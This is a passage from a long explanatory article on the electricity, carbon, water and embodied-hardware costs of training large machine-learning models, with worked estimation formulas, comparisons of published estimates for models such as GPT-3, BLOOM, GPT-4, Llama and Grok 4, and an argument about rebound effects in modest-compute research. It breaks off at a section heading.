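# The environmental and social costs of training large machine-learning models, and the case for research with modest compute

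## What training a large model involves and why its costs are disputed

Training a large machine-learning model means running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, often for weeks or months. This uses electricity and cooling water, and factories first have to make the chips. Since 2019 critics have argued that these costs are too high, that they fall partly on people who gain little from the results, and that they shut out researchers who cannot pay. One proposed remedy is modest-compute research, meaning studies designed to fit a small budget, such as one to eight of the chips that large companies use by the thousand. Its supporters expect it to do less environmental damage and to open the field to more people. They often present these benefits together, although each needs a separate argument.

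### Models, chips and the stages of training

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most large models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight or a parameter, and a large model has billions of them.

A training run sets those numbers. A language model, for instance, takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software compares the prediction with the real text, computes an error score called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

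Compute is the amount of calculation a job needs. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs around 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2025, which is roughly 800,000 times as much.

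Ordinary processors are too slow to train a large model. Training consists mostly of calculations that can run side by side, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of them at once. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do a similar job. Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. A large training run uses many chips that must constantly exchange results, so developers house them in data centres, which provide power, cooling and a fast network. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) puts the price of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000. At that price, ten thousand of them cost $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

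Developers usually train general-purpose models in stages. The first, pretraining, exposes the model to huge amounts of general data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Post-training then prepares the resulting base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This stage has traditionally needed less compute than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces a great many answers.

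Recent "reasoning" models complicate any accounting of costs because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra compute at inference and extra training to teach. Another complication is that the final training run, which produces the released model, follows a long series of experiments, trial settings and failures. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this kind of research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

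### Why developers keep scaling up

Developers build larger models because doing so has worked, and worked predictably. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or compute. The curve is a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, writes the general form as

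L = L∞ + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the compute (or the model size, or the quantity of data), L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. What matters most is α, and it is small. Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.05 for compute, in a fit with no floor term. On that figure ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute.

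Developers spend heavily for a modest fall in loss partly because they can forecast the result of a big run from a set of small ones, which makes the spending less risky. The loss is also only a proxy for what users care about. Particular abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, so a modest fall in loss may bring a skill that smaller models lacked.

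The same assessment found that the compute behind the most compute-intensive models had grown about fivefold a year. The computing for one leading training run cost approximately $500 million, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. Better algorithms were also cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Frontier developers trained bigger models instead of using these gains to reach the same performance with less compute. Academic researchers might respond differently to a similar gain, but the frontier developers' response is evidence against assuming that greater efficiency will reduce total compute.

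### How the debate began

Three papers started the argument. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (June 2019) estimated the electricity use, carbon emissions and financial cost of several language-processing models, including an automated design search that emitted about as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. They separated the cost of training one model from the much larger cost of developing it, and they linked the environmental problem to unequal access, since university groups could not afford the hardware. A month later, in *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (July 2019) used "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy through massive compute and "Green AI" for research that seeks new results without using more compute. They considered Red AI valuable but objected to its dominance, and they wanted to make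 the field "both greener and more inclusive". In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (March 2021) asked whether language models could be too big, at a time when the largest had about 1.6 trillion parameters. They began with environmental harm, which they argued falls on the communities least likely to benefit, and went on to social risks such as bias absorbed from web text. They also noted that running a deployed model might in the long run cost far more than training it.

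Researchers are still making the proposals from those years. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the work behind the speech model Moshi, recommends that the field consider computational budgets when evaluating research and do more work on smaller models. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a small experiment built to test one clear idea should count as a full contribution. Diaz-Rodriguez expects a research culture that values such experiments to widen participation and make AI more sustainable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* also aims for accessibility and sustainability, but proposes market incentives for companies to achieve them.

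### The argument in four claims

The case for modest-compute research comes down to four claims:

1. Large-scale training does environmental harm that matters.
2. A study that uses less compute does less harm.
3. So if more researchers work this way, total harm falls.
4. Cheaper research lets more people take part.

Whether the harm of large-scale training matters depends on how people measure it and what they compare it with. People disagree partly because many developers publish little about how they build their models.

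It is close to common sense that a smaller study does less harm, other things being equal (claim 2). Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency is Not Enough*, examined records of 423,624 small image-recognition networks. Networks of the same size differed widely in training time, and neither size nor training time reliably predicted the energy used. Some techniques that remove calculations even raise energy use, because the hardware runs the remaining ones inefficiently. The carbon released also depends on where and when the job runs. Still, a study that needs one GPU for a day will nearly always do less damage than one that needs a thousand GPUs for a month.

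The argument has a gap at the step to a lower total (claim 3). Total harm is the harm per study multiplied by the number of studies. Suppose 100 research groups each run one study of 1,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 100,000, and then all switch to a method that needs only 250. If each group still runs one study, the total drops to 25,000. If each runs four studies because they now need less compute, the total returns to 100,000, and at five it reaches 125,000. More generally, if a study needs a fraction f of the compute it used to, the total falls only if the number of studies grows by less than a factor of 1/f, which claim 2 does not establish.

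Wright and colleagues describe how making a model more efficient might increase energy use. A researcher improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two and in half the time, which cuts each run to a quarter of the GPU-hours. The researcher then trains for longer, adds data and tries many more settings, and ends up using more energy than the original model would have needed. Schwartz and colleagues treat the computation behind a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D the size of the dataset and H the number of experiments with different settings. The researcher in this example lowers E, but loses the saving by raising D and H.

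Economists call this a rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain increases use and the extra use cancels part or all of the saving. When consumption ends up higher than before, the effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists two conditions for a direct rebound: an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand for the product, here computing power. Elastic demand means that people buy much more when the price drops. Researchers who always have another experiment to run seem to fit that description, though how strongly they respond to price is an empirical question.

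Even if nobody ran extra experiments, a modest study would lower emissions only when it replaced a bigger one. If a doctoral student chooses a small experiment while a company trains its next product as planned, emissions fall only by the difference between the student's experiment and the one the student would otherwise have run. On a university cluster with a permanent queue, the reduction is smaller still, because a smaller job mostly lets the next person start sooner and the machines draw about as much power as before.

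None of this proves that total harm would rise, or even stay level. If researchers stop once they have answered a fixed list of questions, studies that use less compute do lower the total. But concluding that total harm would fall requires evidence about behaviour, which writers on sustainable computing have often left out. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026), a review of ten years of papers from a workshop on computing within ecological limits, found that around 60 percent mentioned efficiency but only around 20 percent also dealt with rebound. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, reports that 31 percent of the studies it covers on AI's systemic impacts address rebound.

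Wider participation (claim 4) does not depend on the world's total emissions, because whether a student can afford a study depends on the price of that one study. Schwartz and colleagues wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a first-rate paper, and that could happen even in a year when the field's electricity use doubled. But wider participation makes it somewhat harder to reduce emissions, since every newcomer who runs a study that would not otherwise have happened adds to the total. In the example above, 50 new groups running one 250-hour study each would add 12,500 GPU-hours, which is perhaps a small increase for 50 more groups.

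Access to research can also widen without any reduction in compute. Strubell and colleagues recommended a government-funded computing service for academics, which would let more people take part by giving them more GPU time. Conversely, a steep electricity tax could reduce emissions while driving the poorest laboratories out of the field.

Cheaper experiments alone may not allow more researchers to take part. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), on training language models with limited resources, observes that even with an openly available model, researchers need storage and engineering expertise, as well as compute, to reproduce or extend results. Reviewers can also be an obstacle. Diaz-Rodriguez complains of a "complexity premium", the habit of treating scale as a sign of seriousness, which may keep a cheap, well-designed study from being published. Some researchers reply that unequal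 resources are a matter for funding and policy and should not influence what counts as good evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that standards that systematically exclude many researchers harm knowledge as well as fairness.

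## How a training run's electricity, carbon and water are calculated

Analysts calculate almost every published figure for a training run's footprint by multiplying a series of estimates. They work out how much computation the run needs, convert that into hours of chip time and then into electricity, and multiply the electricity by the carbon and water associated with each kilowatt-hour. An error at any step changes the result in proportion, so doubling the assumed power doubles the estimated carbon from electricity. Making the chips adds a further amount.

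The examples here are the training runs of two models. One is the small language model described earlier, with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, which a student could afford to train. The other is Grok 4, a large model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

### From calculation to chip time

The chain starts with Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, which put the small model at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

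training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule fits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full parameter count would give a figure that is far too high.

The next link turns FLOP into hours:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second the chip can perform, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, which is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, the small run takes about 84 H100-hours, or ten and a half hours on a server with eight chips.

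Peak speed is easy to get wrong. The *HGX* data sheet from Climatiq, an emissions-data company, lists a board of eight H100s at 16 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP), twice the speed used above. The higher number assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros, which it cannot do in ordinary training. Using that number in the formula halves the estimate.

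Utilisation is harder to determine because few developers publish it. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) avoided needing it where they could by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run. They consider this method more reliable, but had both numbers for only 131 of the 897 models in their database. For another 103, they used the FLOP formula with a utilisation of about 27 percent, which they derived by comparing the two methods. At 27 percent, the small run would need 125 hours instead of 84. In *End-To-End Carbon Footprint Assessment and Modeling of Deep Learning*, Faiz, Jiang and Chen predict utilisation from the size of the model and how the job is spread over the chips. Their values for three language models on various chips ranged from 19.7 to 39 percent.

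For Grok 4, the research institute Epoch AI estimated chip time directly, without the FLOP formula, at 246 million H100-hours. It based this estimate on what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on an assumption about how much the company had scaled up. xAI's public statements are often vague, and Epoch AI describes the uncertainty in the estimate as significant. All the Grok 4 figures that follow depend on it.

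### From chip time to electricity

electricity = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × server overhead × PUE

The H100's rated power, the maximum its maker specifies, is 700 watts. Epoch AI assumes that the GPU averages three-quarters of this during training, or 525 watts. It multiplies this by 2.03 to include server overhead, the other computing equipment that a GPU needs, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. This equipment is therefore assumed to use slightly more power than the GPU itself. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion add 20 percent.

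With power in kilowatts, the two runs come out as follows:

- small run: 84 × 0.525 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 108 kWh
- Grok 4: 246 million × 0.525 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 315 million kWh, or 315 GWh

Epoch AI rounds the second figure to 310 GWh. It is almost three million times the first.

This formula should not include utilisation, because a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed may still draw most of its rated power, since moving data also takes electricity. Three-quarters of rated power seems, if anything, a little low. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers are 80 percent busy and that an idle server draws 20 percent of its rated power. If power rises linearly between idle and full load, such a server draws 84 percent of its rated power on average.

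Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured still higher power use in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. They recorded each GPU's power more than once a second while building the Olmo 3 language models. Their totals for the larger model's main training stages imply an average of about 650 watts per H100, or 92 percent of its power rating.

Overhead is less certain than GPU power, because analysts usually take it from equipment specifications. In a separate calculation for a newer Nvidia system at peak load, Epoch AI multiplied factors of 1.53 for equipment inside the server, 1.14 for equipment outside it and 1.4 for cooling and power losses, for a total of 2.44. The Grok 4 factors, 2.03 and 1.2, multiply to the same total but divide the overhead differently. An analyst who combined the 2.03 from the Grok 4 calculation with the 1.4 from the other would overestimate the total by 17 percent.

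Morrison and colleagues multiplied the 1.53 and 1.14 by their own data centre's PUE of 1.2, for a total overhead factor of 2.09. They arrive at 1.35 kWh per H100-hour, close to the 1.28 in the Grok 4 calculation, because their higher GPU reading and lower overhead largely offset each other. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since both overhead figures draw on Epoch AI.

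### From electricity to carbon and water

carbon = electricity × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. Analysts express it in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Epoch AI uses 0.49 kg per kWh, a general figure for natural gas, because gas turbines supplied most of the power for xAI's data centre in Memphis. That gives 154,000 tonnes (tCO2e) for Grok 4. The small run would emit 53 kg on the same power supply.

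Location can change this result more than any other factor in the calculation. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, compares coal-burning West Virginia, which emits 840 kg per megawatt-hour, with hydroelectric Seattle, which emits 80 kg. The small run would emit 91 kg in West Virginia and under 9 kg in Seattle. SIGARCH's two European examples differ by a larger ratio, with 760 kg per megawatt-hour in Bełchatów, Poland, and 10 kg in Oslo.

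Water needs two terms:

water = electricity × (litres per kWh on site + litres per kWh at the power plant)

Data centres often cool their equipment by evaporating water, and many power plants evaporate water too. For Grok 4's training run, Epoch AI assumed an average of 1.8 litres per kWh on site and about 0.6 litres per kWh (158 US gallons per megawatt-hour) for gas power. At these rates, the total is 754 million litres, three-quarters of it on site.

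That on-site share is a general average, and the actual value depends on the cooling system. The data centre in Morrison and colleagues' study recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop and consumes none on site. Generating its electricity consumes 1.29 litres per kWh. The small run would use about 140 litres there and about 260 under the Grok 4 assumptions. With closed-loop cooling, Grok 4's total would fall to around 190 million litres.

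Some published estimates of language models' water use leave out the water used at the power plant. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, partly blame this omission for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Two water figures are therefore comparable only if both include the same terms.

### Emissions from making the hardware

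Carbon from running the machines counts as operational emissions. Embodied emissions come from mining the materials, making the chips and servers, delivering them and eventually disposing of them. The hardware will serve many jobs, so each run gets a share. Fernandez and colleagues divide it by time:

embodied share = (hours used ÷ hours in the hardware's life) × embodied emissions of the hardware

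They add that researchers have not agreed on the best way to divide these emissions. The Climatiq sheet lists the board of eight H100s at 1,312 kg CO2e, or 164 kg per chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is 4.7 grams per GPU-hour. Over five years, the central assumption used by Smith and colleagues, it is 3.7 grams. If the chip is idle half the time, the emissions per working hour double.

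Other estimates are much higher. Morrison and colleagues use 13 grams per GPU-hour. Morand and colleagues attribute 3,300 tonnes of embodied emissions to the 57 million GPU-hours used for OpenAI's GPT-4, or 58 grams per GPU-hour on the older A100 chip. Part of the twelvefold spread arises because Climatiq's figure covers only the GPU board, while Morand and colleagues model a whole server, including its processors and memory. For the small run, estimated embodied emissions range from 0.4 to 4.9 kg, compared with 53 kg from gas-fired electricity.

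Embodied emissions make up 4 percent of the total in Morrison and colleagues' accounts and 24 to 35 percent in those of Faiz and colleagues. Morand and colleagues found a median of 23 percent and a maximum of 58 percent across a decade of models. The share is higher where electricity is clean, because operational emissions shrink while manufacturing emissions stay the same. Carbon figures also understate the environmental damage from manufacturing. Hardware production accounted for at least 89 percent of metal depletion in every case Morand and colleagues measured.

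Manufacturers' figures can understate the embodied carbon of a training run. NVIDIA gives the embodied carbon of the same eight-chip board as 0.66 grams per exaFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP) over the product's life. Dividing the board's 1,312 kg by that figure gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take four years of running without a pause at the listed speed of 16 petaFLOP per second. A real training job reaches perhaps a fifth of that speed, so its embodied carbon per FLOP is about five times as high.

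### Why two estimates for Grok 4 differ by half

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tonnes, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Much of the difference comes from Stanford HAI's method, which the report's appendix describes. Stanford HAI used the online calculator from Lacoste, Luccioni and colleagues' *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019). For newer chips such as the H100, it substituted the A100, which is rated at 400 watts.

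The appendix does not show its arithmetic, but we can reconstruct it. Multiplying 246 million GPU-hours by 0.4 kW and by 0.74 kg per kWh gives exactly the reported 72,816 tonnes, with no allowance for server overhead or PUE. The same two factors give the report's 59,200 tonnes for Grok 3 if that run took a round 200 million GPU-hours. Because both matches are exact, the report probably used these factors.

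| Step | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI, reconstructed | Epoch AI ÷ Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 246 million | 246 million | 1.0 |
| Average power per GPU | 525 W | 400 W | 1.3 |
| Server overhead × PUE | 2.44 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Electricity | 315 GWh | 98 GWh | 3.2 |
| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Emissions | 154,000 t | 72,816 t | 2.1 |

Stanford HAI's electricity estimate is less than a third of Epoch AI's, but Stanford HAI uses a higher carbon intensity, so the two carbon estimates are closer. Applying Stanford HAI's carbon intensity of 0.74 to Epoch AI's electricity estimate would give about 233,000 tonnes.

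Epoch AI's estimate is better because it uses the chip that xAI used, includes the rest of the data centre and reflects the actual fuel. Stanford HAI set each model's region by where the development team was based, so its method doesn't account for a data centre with its own gas supply. But 0.49 may be too low for Memphis, since mobile turbines usually burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than large gas plants. The identical GPU-hours are not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI's database is one of Stanford HAI's two sources for chip counts and durations.

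### Which inputs matter most

The values used above give 53 kg for the small run. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others the same. The last alternative for PUE comes from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, which puts the global average at around 1.6 but assumes 1.3 for the newer sites that mostly house AI.

| Input | Value used above | Alternative | Carbon, kg |
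|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 27% (Morand and colleagues) | 78 |
| Average GPU power | 525 W | 650 W (Morrison and colleagues) | 65 |
| Server overhead | 2.03 | left out | 26 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.6 (Uptime Institute) | 70 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg/kWh | 0.08, Seattle (SIGARCH) | 9 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg/kWh | 0.84, West Virginia (SIGARCH) | 91 |

Carbon intensity changes the result most, by a factor of ten between the two American locations. Leaving out server overhead has the next largest effect, and is an easy mistake because people tend to think of the GPU. PUE makes a modest difference, though it gets a good deal of attention.

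The input that most needs checking depends on who is making the estimate. A student who has just trained the small model knows the GPU-hours exactly but needs to find out about the local grid. For an outsider studying a commercial model, GPU-hours may be the least reliable input, and careful work on the later steps cannot correct a bad guess.

### Choosing a carbon intensity

Even when the location is known, the grid has more than one carbon intensity. The average intensity is the grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. The marginal intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity from whichever power plant increases its output when demand rises slightly.

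The average and marginal figures can differ widely. If a grid gets 80 percent of its electricity from dams and 20 percent from gas plants that emit 0.49 kg per kWh, the average is about 0.1 kg per kWh, ignoring the dams' own small emissions. But if the dams already produce all they can, the extra electricity comes entirely from gas, and the marginal figure is 0.49. The small run emits 11 kg by the average figure and 53 kg by the marginal one.

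Average intensity suits an inventory, where everyone's shares have to add up to the real total, while marginal intensity suits a decision about a training run, because it estimates how much emissions would change if the run did not happen. The claim that smaller studies lower emissions is about such a change, so marginal figures are in principle the right ones for it. They are harder to get because nobody can directly observe which power plant responded to a particular job, and because steady demand over several years affects which plants companies build as well as how much existing plants run.

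The reported carbon also depends on how a company treats its electricity contracts. Under location-based accounting, it multiplies its electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the local grid and ignores any clean power it has bought elsewhere. Under market-based accounting, it counts the emissions of the generators it has contracts with, and may also count renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and the generator can sell it separately from the electricity. A company that trains the small model in West Virginia and buys enough certificates can therefore report 91 kg by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, although the same coal plants run in both cases.

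A location-based figure is safer for comparing training runs, because it doesn't depend on clean-power purchases that may have had no effect. Supporters of market-based accounting point out that it rewards companies for buying clean power, and a long contract can indeed persuade a bank to finance a new wind farm. But a certificate from a dam that has operated for decades probably adds no clean power. A company can also match a year's consumption with solar power generated at midday, even though its chips run all night. If a developer gives only the market-based figure, readers can't tell how much electricity from fossil fuels the run used.

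The website ML CO2 Impact, which hosts the calculator by Lacoste and colleagues, generates a paragraph for researchers to paste into their papers. The paragraph sensibly states the total emissions first and then, separately, the percentage that the cloud provider offset.

### Meters and calculators

Researchers can use free software to estimate the carbon footprint of their own work. CodeCarbon and Carbontracker run alongside the training program, read the hardware's built-in power sensors and multiply the energy used by a carbon intensity for the location. Carbontracker can also forecast the total after the first part of a run, so the researcher can stop early. Green Algorithms and ML CO2 Impact calculate the footprint from the hardware, hours and location the user enters, without measuring anything. LLMCarbon, which Faiz and colleagues describe, uses the planned model, hardware and data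 centre to predict the footprint before training starts.

Measuring power matters most when the workload is uneven across GPUs. During one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, some GPUs generated practice answers and others trained on them. The first group drew about 600 watts each, close to their rated 700. The second group was idle roughly three-quarters of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts each, so an estimate based on the rating would have overstated its electricity use by a factor of three to five.

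But a meter covers only the equipment it is attached to. Chip sensors miss the network switches, the fans and the cooling plant, and someone still has to add these with multipliers. This is why a measured figure can be further from the truth than an estimated one. The small run shows how much the choice of method matters, with chip time held at 84 hours throughout:

| Method | Electricity, kWh |
|---|---|
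| Rated power of an A100 as a stand-in, no overhead | 34 |
| GPU sensor reading 525 W, PUE of 1.2, no server overhead | 53 |
| Rated power of an H100, no overhead | 59 |
| Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4 | 108 |
| Morrison and colleagues' metered power and overhead | 114 |

The highest electricity figure is more than three times the lowest, even before a carbon intensity is applied. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each method includes, and very little comes from sensor accuracy.

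Methods agree much better when they cover the same things and start from good information. Faiz and colleagues report that LLMCarbon's results came within 8.2 percent of the footprints Google had published for its own language models. They also report that its estimate of embodied emissions for one of Meta's language models differed by at most 6.4 percent from that of a more detailed model, which accounts for where and when each chip is made. Both tests used language models with well-documented training. For a model like Grok 4, LLMCarbon would need the same uncertain inputs as a calculation by hand.

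## What training well-known models has cost, 2019 to 2026

Published estimates for training a single model range from a few kilograms of CO2e to more than 150,000 tonnes. Much of that range comes from differences in model size. The rest comes from what each estimator counted, how much they could measure and which power supply they assumed.

### The "five cars" estimate and its correction

The best-known number in the debate comes from Strubell and colleagues, who estimated in 2019 that one project had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. The project was an architecture search, in which software trains many candidate designs to find a better one. In the same table, they estimated 192 pounds (87 kg) for one ordinary training run of the larger Transformer, an early version of the design behind most of today's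 language models. Both numbers appeared under the heading "Training one model", and newspapers later reported the emissions from the search as those from training a model.

Google researchers had run the search and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues estimated that these steps would take 32,623 hours on one of Google's TPUs, but they could not convert TPU hours into electricity because the chip's power draw was not public. So they estimated the time on a machine with eight GPUs instead, which came to 274,120 hours. That estimate matches the speed of the larger Transformer, as if every step of the search had trained a full-size model.

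In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the total from Google's own records. Seven of the nine authors worked at Google, including one who had worked on the search. The paper explained that the search had trained small models on a stand-in task that needed less compute, and that the researchers had scaled up only the best designs. The search ran on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days, used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, about a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions.

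Patterson and colleagues found that the original estimate was 88 times too high, which matches the published numbers. The estimate of electricity use fell from 656 MWh to 7.5 MWh, a factor of 87. Both teams used almost the same carbon intensity, so cleaner power does not explain the difference. Patterson and colleagues attribute a factor of 18.7 to the confusion over model size. The remaining factor of 4.7 reflects Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

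Strubell and colleagues had estimated the TPU time almost exactly. The actual run used 200 chips for 6.8 days, or 32,640 hours. Patterson and colleagues measured 208 watts per TPU, including its share of the server. With that figure, the 2019 method would have given less than 5 tonnes. Nearly all of the error arose because the TPU's power draw was unpublished, so Strubell and colleagues had to convert to GPUs.

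Patterson and colleagues also object to attributing the search's emissions to any single model, because developers can reuse the resulting design. They estimate that the new design cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes when Google trained a chatbot called Meena, 15 times what the search had emitted. This estimate assumes Google would otherwise have trained Meena to the same standard with the older design.

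### GPT-3 and BLOOM

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training it used 1,287 MWh of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The electricity estimate is fairly solid because OpenAI supplied measurements of chip speed and power, the total computation and the data centre's PUE. The carbon estimate is weaker because it uses the average carbon intensity of the United States, 0.429 kg per kWh, instead of the figure for the Microsoft data centre where the model was trained. The carbon estimate also covers only the final training run and excludes hardware manufacturing.

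BLOOM, released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers built it through the BigScience project and trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives two totals for its emissions, 24.7 and 50.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The lower total is 1.08 million GPU-hours multiplied by the A100's rated power of 400 watts and the French grid's 57 grams per kWh. The higher total adds 14.6 tonnes for the power that servers draw even when idle and 11.2 tonnes for making the servers and GPUs.

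To measure idle power, Luccioni and colleagues recorded the cluster's power draw with its servers off, then idle, then training BLOOM. Networks, storage and cooling drew 27 kW, idle servers added 64 kW, and training added 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. Only a little over half of the electricity therefore went to the training calculations.

These readings can be used to check the published total. A steady 200 kW over the 118 days of training comes to 568 MWh, or 32 tonnes. The published total includes 39 tonnes for electricity, which is higher because it adds idle power, scaled from the experiment, to GPU power based on the chip's rating. Using the meter readings instead would lower the total, including hardware, from 50.5 tonnes to about 44. The difference is small, and BLOOM remains one of the best-documented large training runs. Luccioni and colleagues also report that the final run was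 only part of the project's computing.

### GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed how much electricity it used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so outsiders have had to estimate the resulting emissions. Most estimates fall between about 5,000 and 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Stanford HAI estimates emissions of 5,184 tonnes but does not state its inputs beside the number. Running 25,000 A100s for 90 days at their rated 400 watts would use 21.6 GWh. At a carbon intensity of 0.24 kg per kWh, that gives exactly 5,184 tonnes, though a single match could be a coincidence. If Stanford HAI did use these inputs, its estimate leaves out servers and cooling, as the same report's estimate for Grok 4 appears to.

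Morand and colleagues estimate about 15,000 tonnes. They start from 57 million GPU-hours, only slightly more than the 54 million in that reconstruction, but they count the electricity used by whole servers and apply a PUE of 1.2, which brings the total to 32.8 GWh. They also use the average American carbon intensity, which is higher than 0.24, and add 3,300 tonnes for making the hardware.

Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) give the widest range, 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes, in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*. They multiply one electricity estimate from the International Energy Agency, which works out at about 42 GWh, by carbon intensities from 0.1 to 0.445 kg per kWh, so the whole range comes from not knowing how clean the power was.

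At Morand and colleagues' carbon intensity of about 0.37, the three electricity figures correspond to roughly 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tonnes, excluding hardware. Even if OpenAI revealed where it trained the model, these estimates would still differ by a factor of two because the electricity figures do.

*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) instead multiplies an estimate of GPT-4's total training computation, 2.1 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by 200 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which gives 4,200 to 6,000 tonnes. It describes its sources for the computation as speculative and cites two other estimates, 9,700 and 12,456 tonnes. All these estimates probably rest on much the same unconfirmed reports about OpenAI's hardware, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

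### Llama and Grok

Meta reports emissions for its Llama models in the model card, an information sheet published with each release. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, the card lists 30.84 million H100-hours and location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Two smaller models in the same family bring the location-based total to 11,390 tonnes. The card also gives a market-based total of zero, because Meta says it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy.

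Only Meta knows the GPU-hours, but there is little reason to doubt its figure. The power draw is an assumption. According to the copy in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, Meta used each GPU's peak capacity, 700 watts, adjusted for the efficiency of the data centre. This probably overstates the GPU's own draw but seems to leave out the rest of the server. Using Epoch AI's power and overhead assumptions for Grok 4 would raise the emissions estimate by about half, to 13,600 tonnes.

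Meta reports 1,999 tonnes, again location-based, for the Llama 4 models of 2025, according to a copy of the model card on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. The card covers Meta's openly released models and presumably leaves out Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta had only previewed. Stanford HAI lists Behemoth among the models that drew more than 100 megawatts during training.

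The highest estimates are those for Grok 4, 72,816 tonnes from Stanford HAI and about 154,000 from Epoch AI.

### Large models with low estimates

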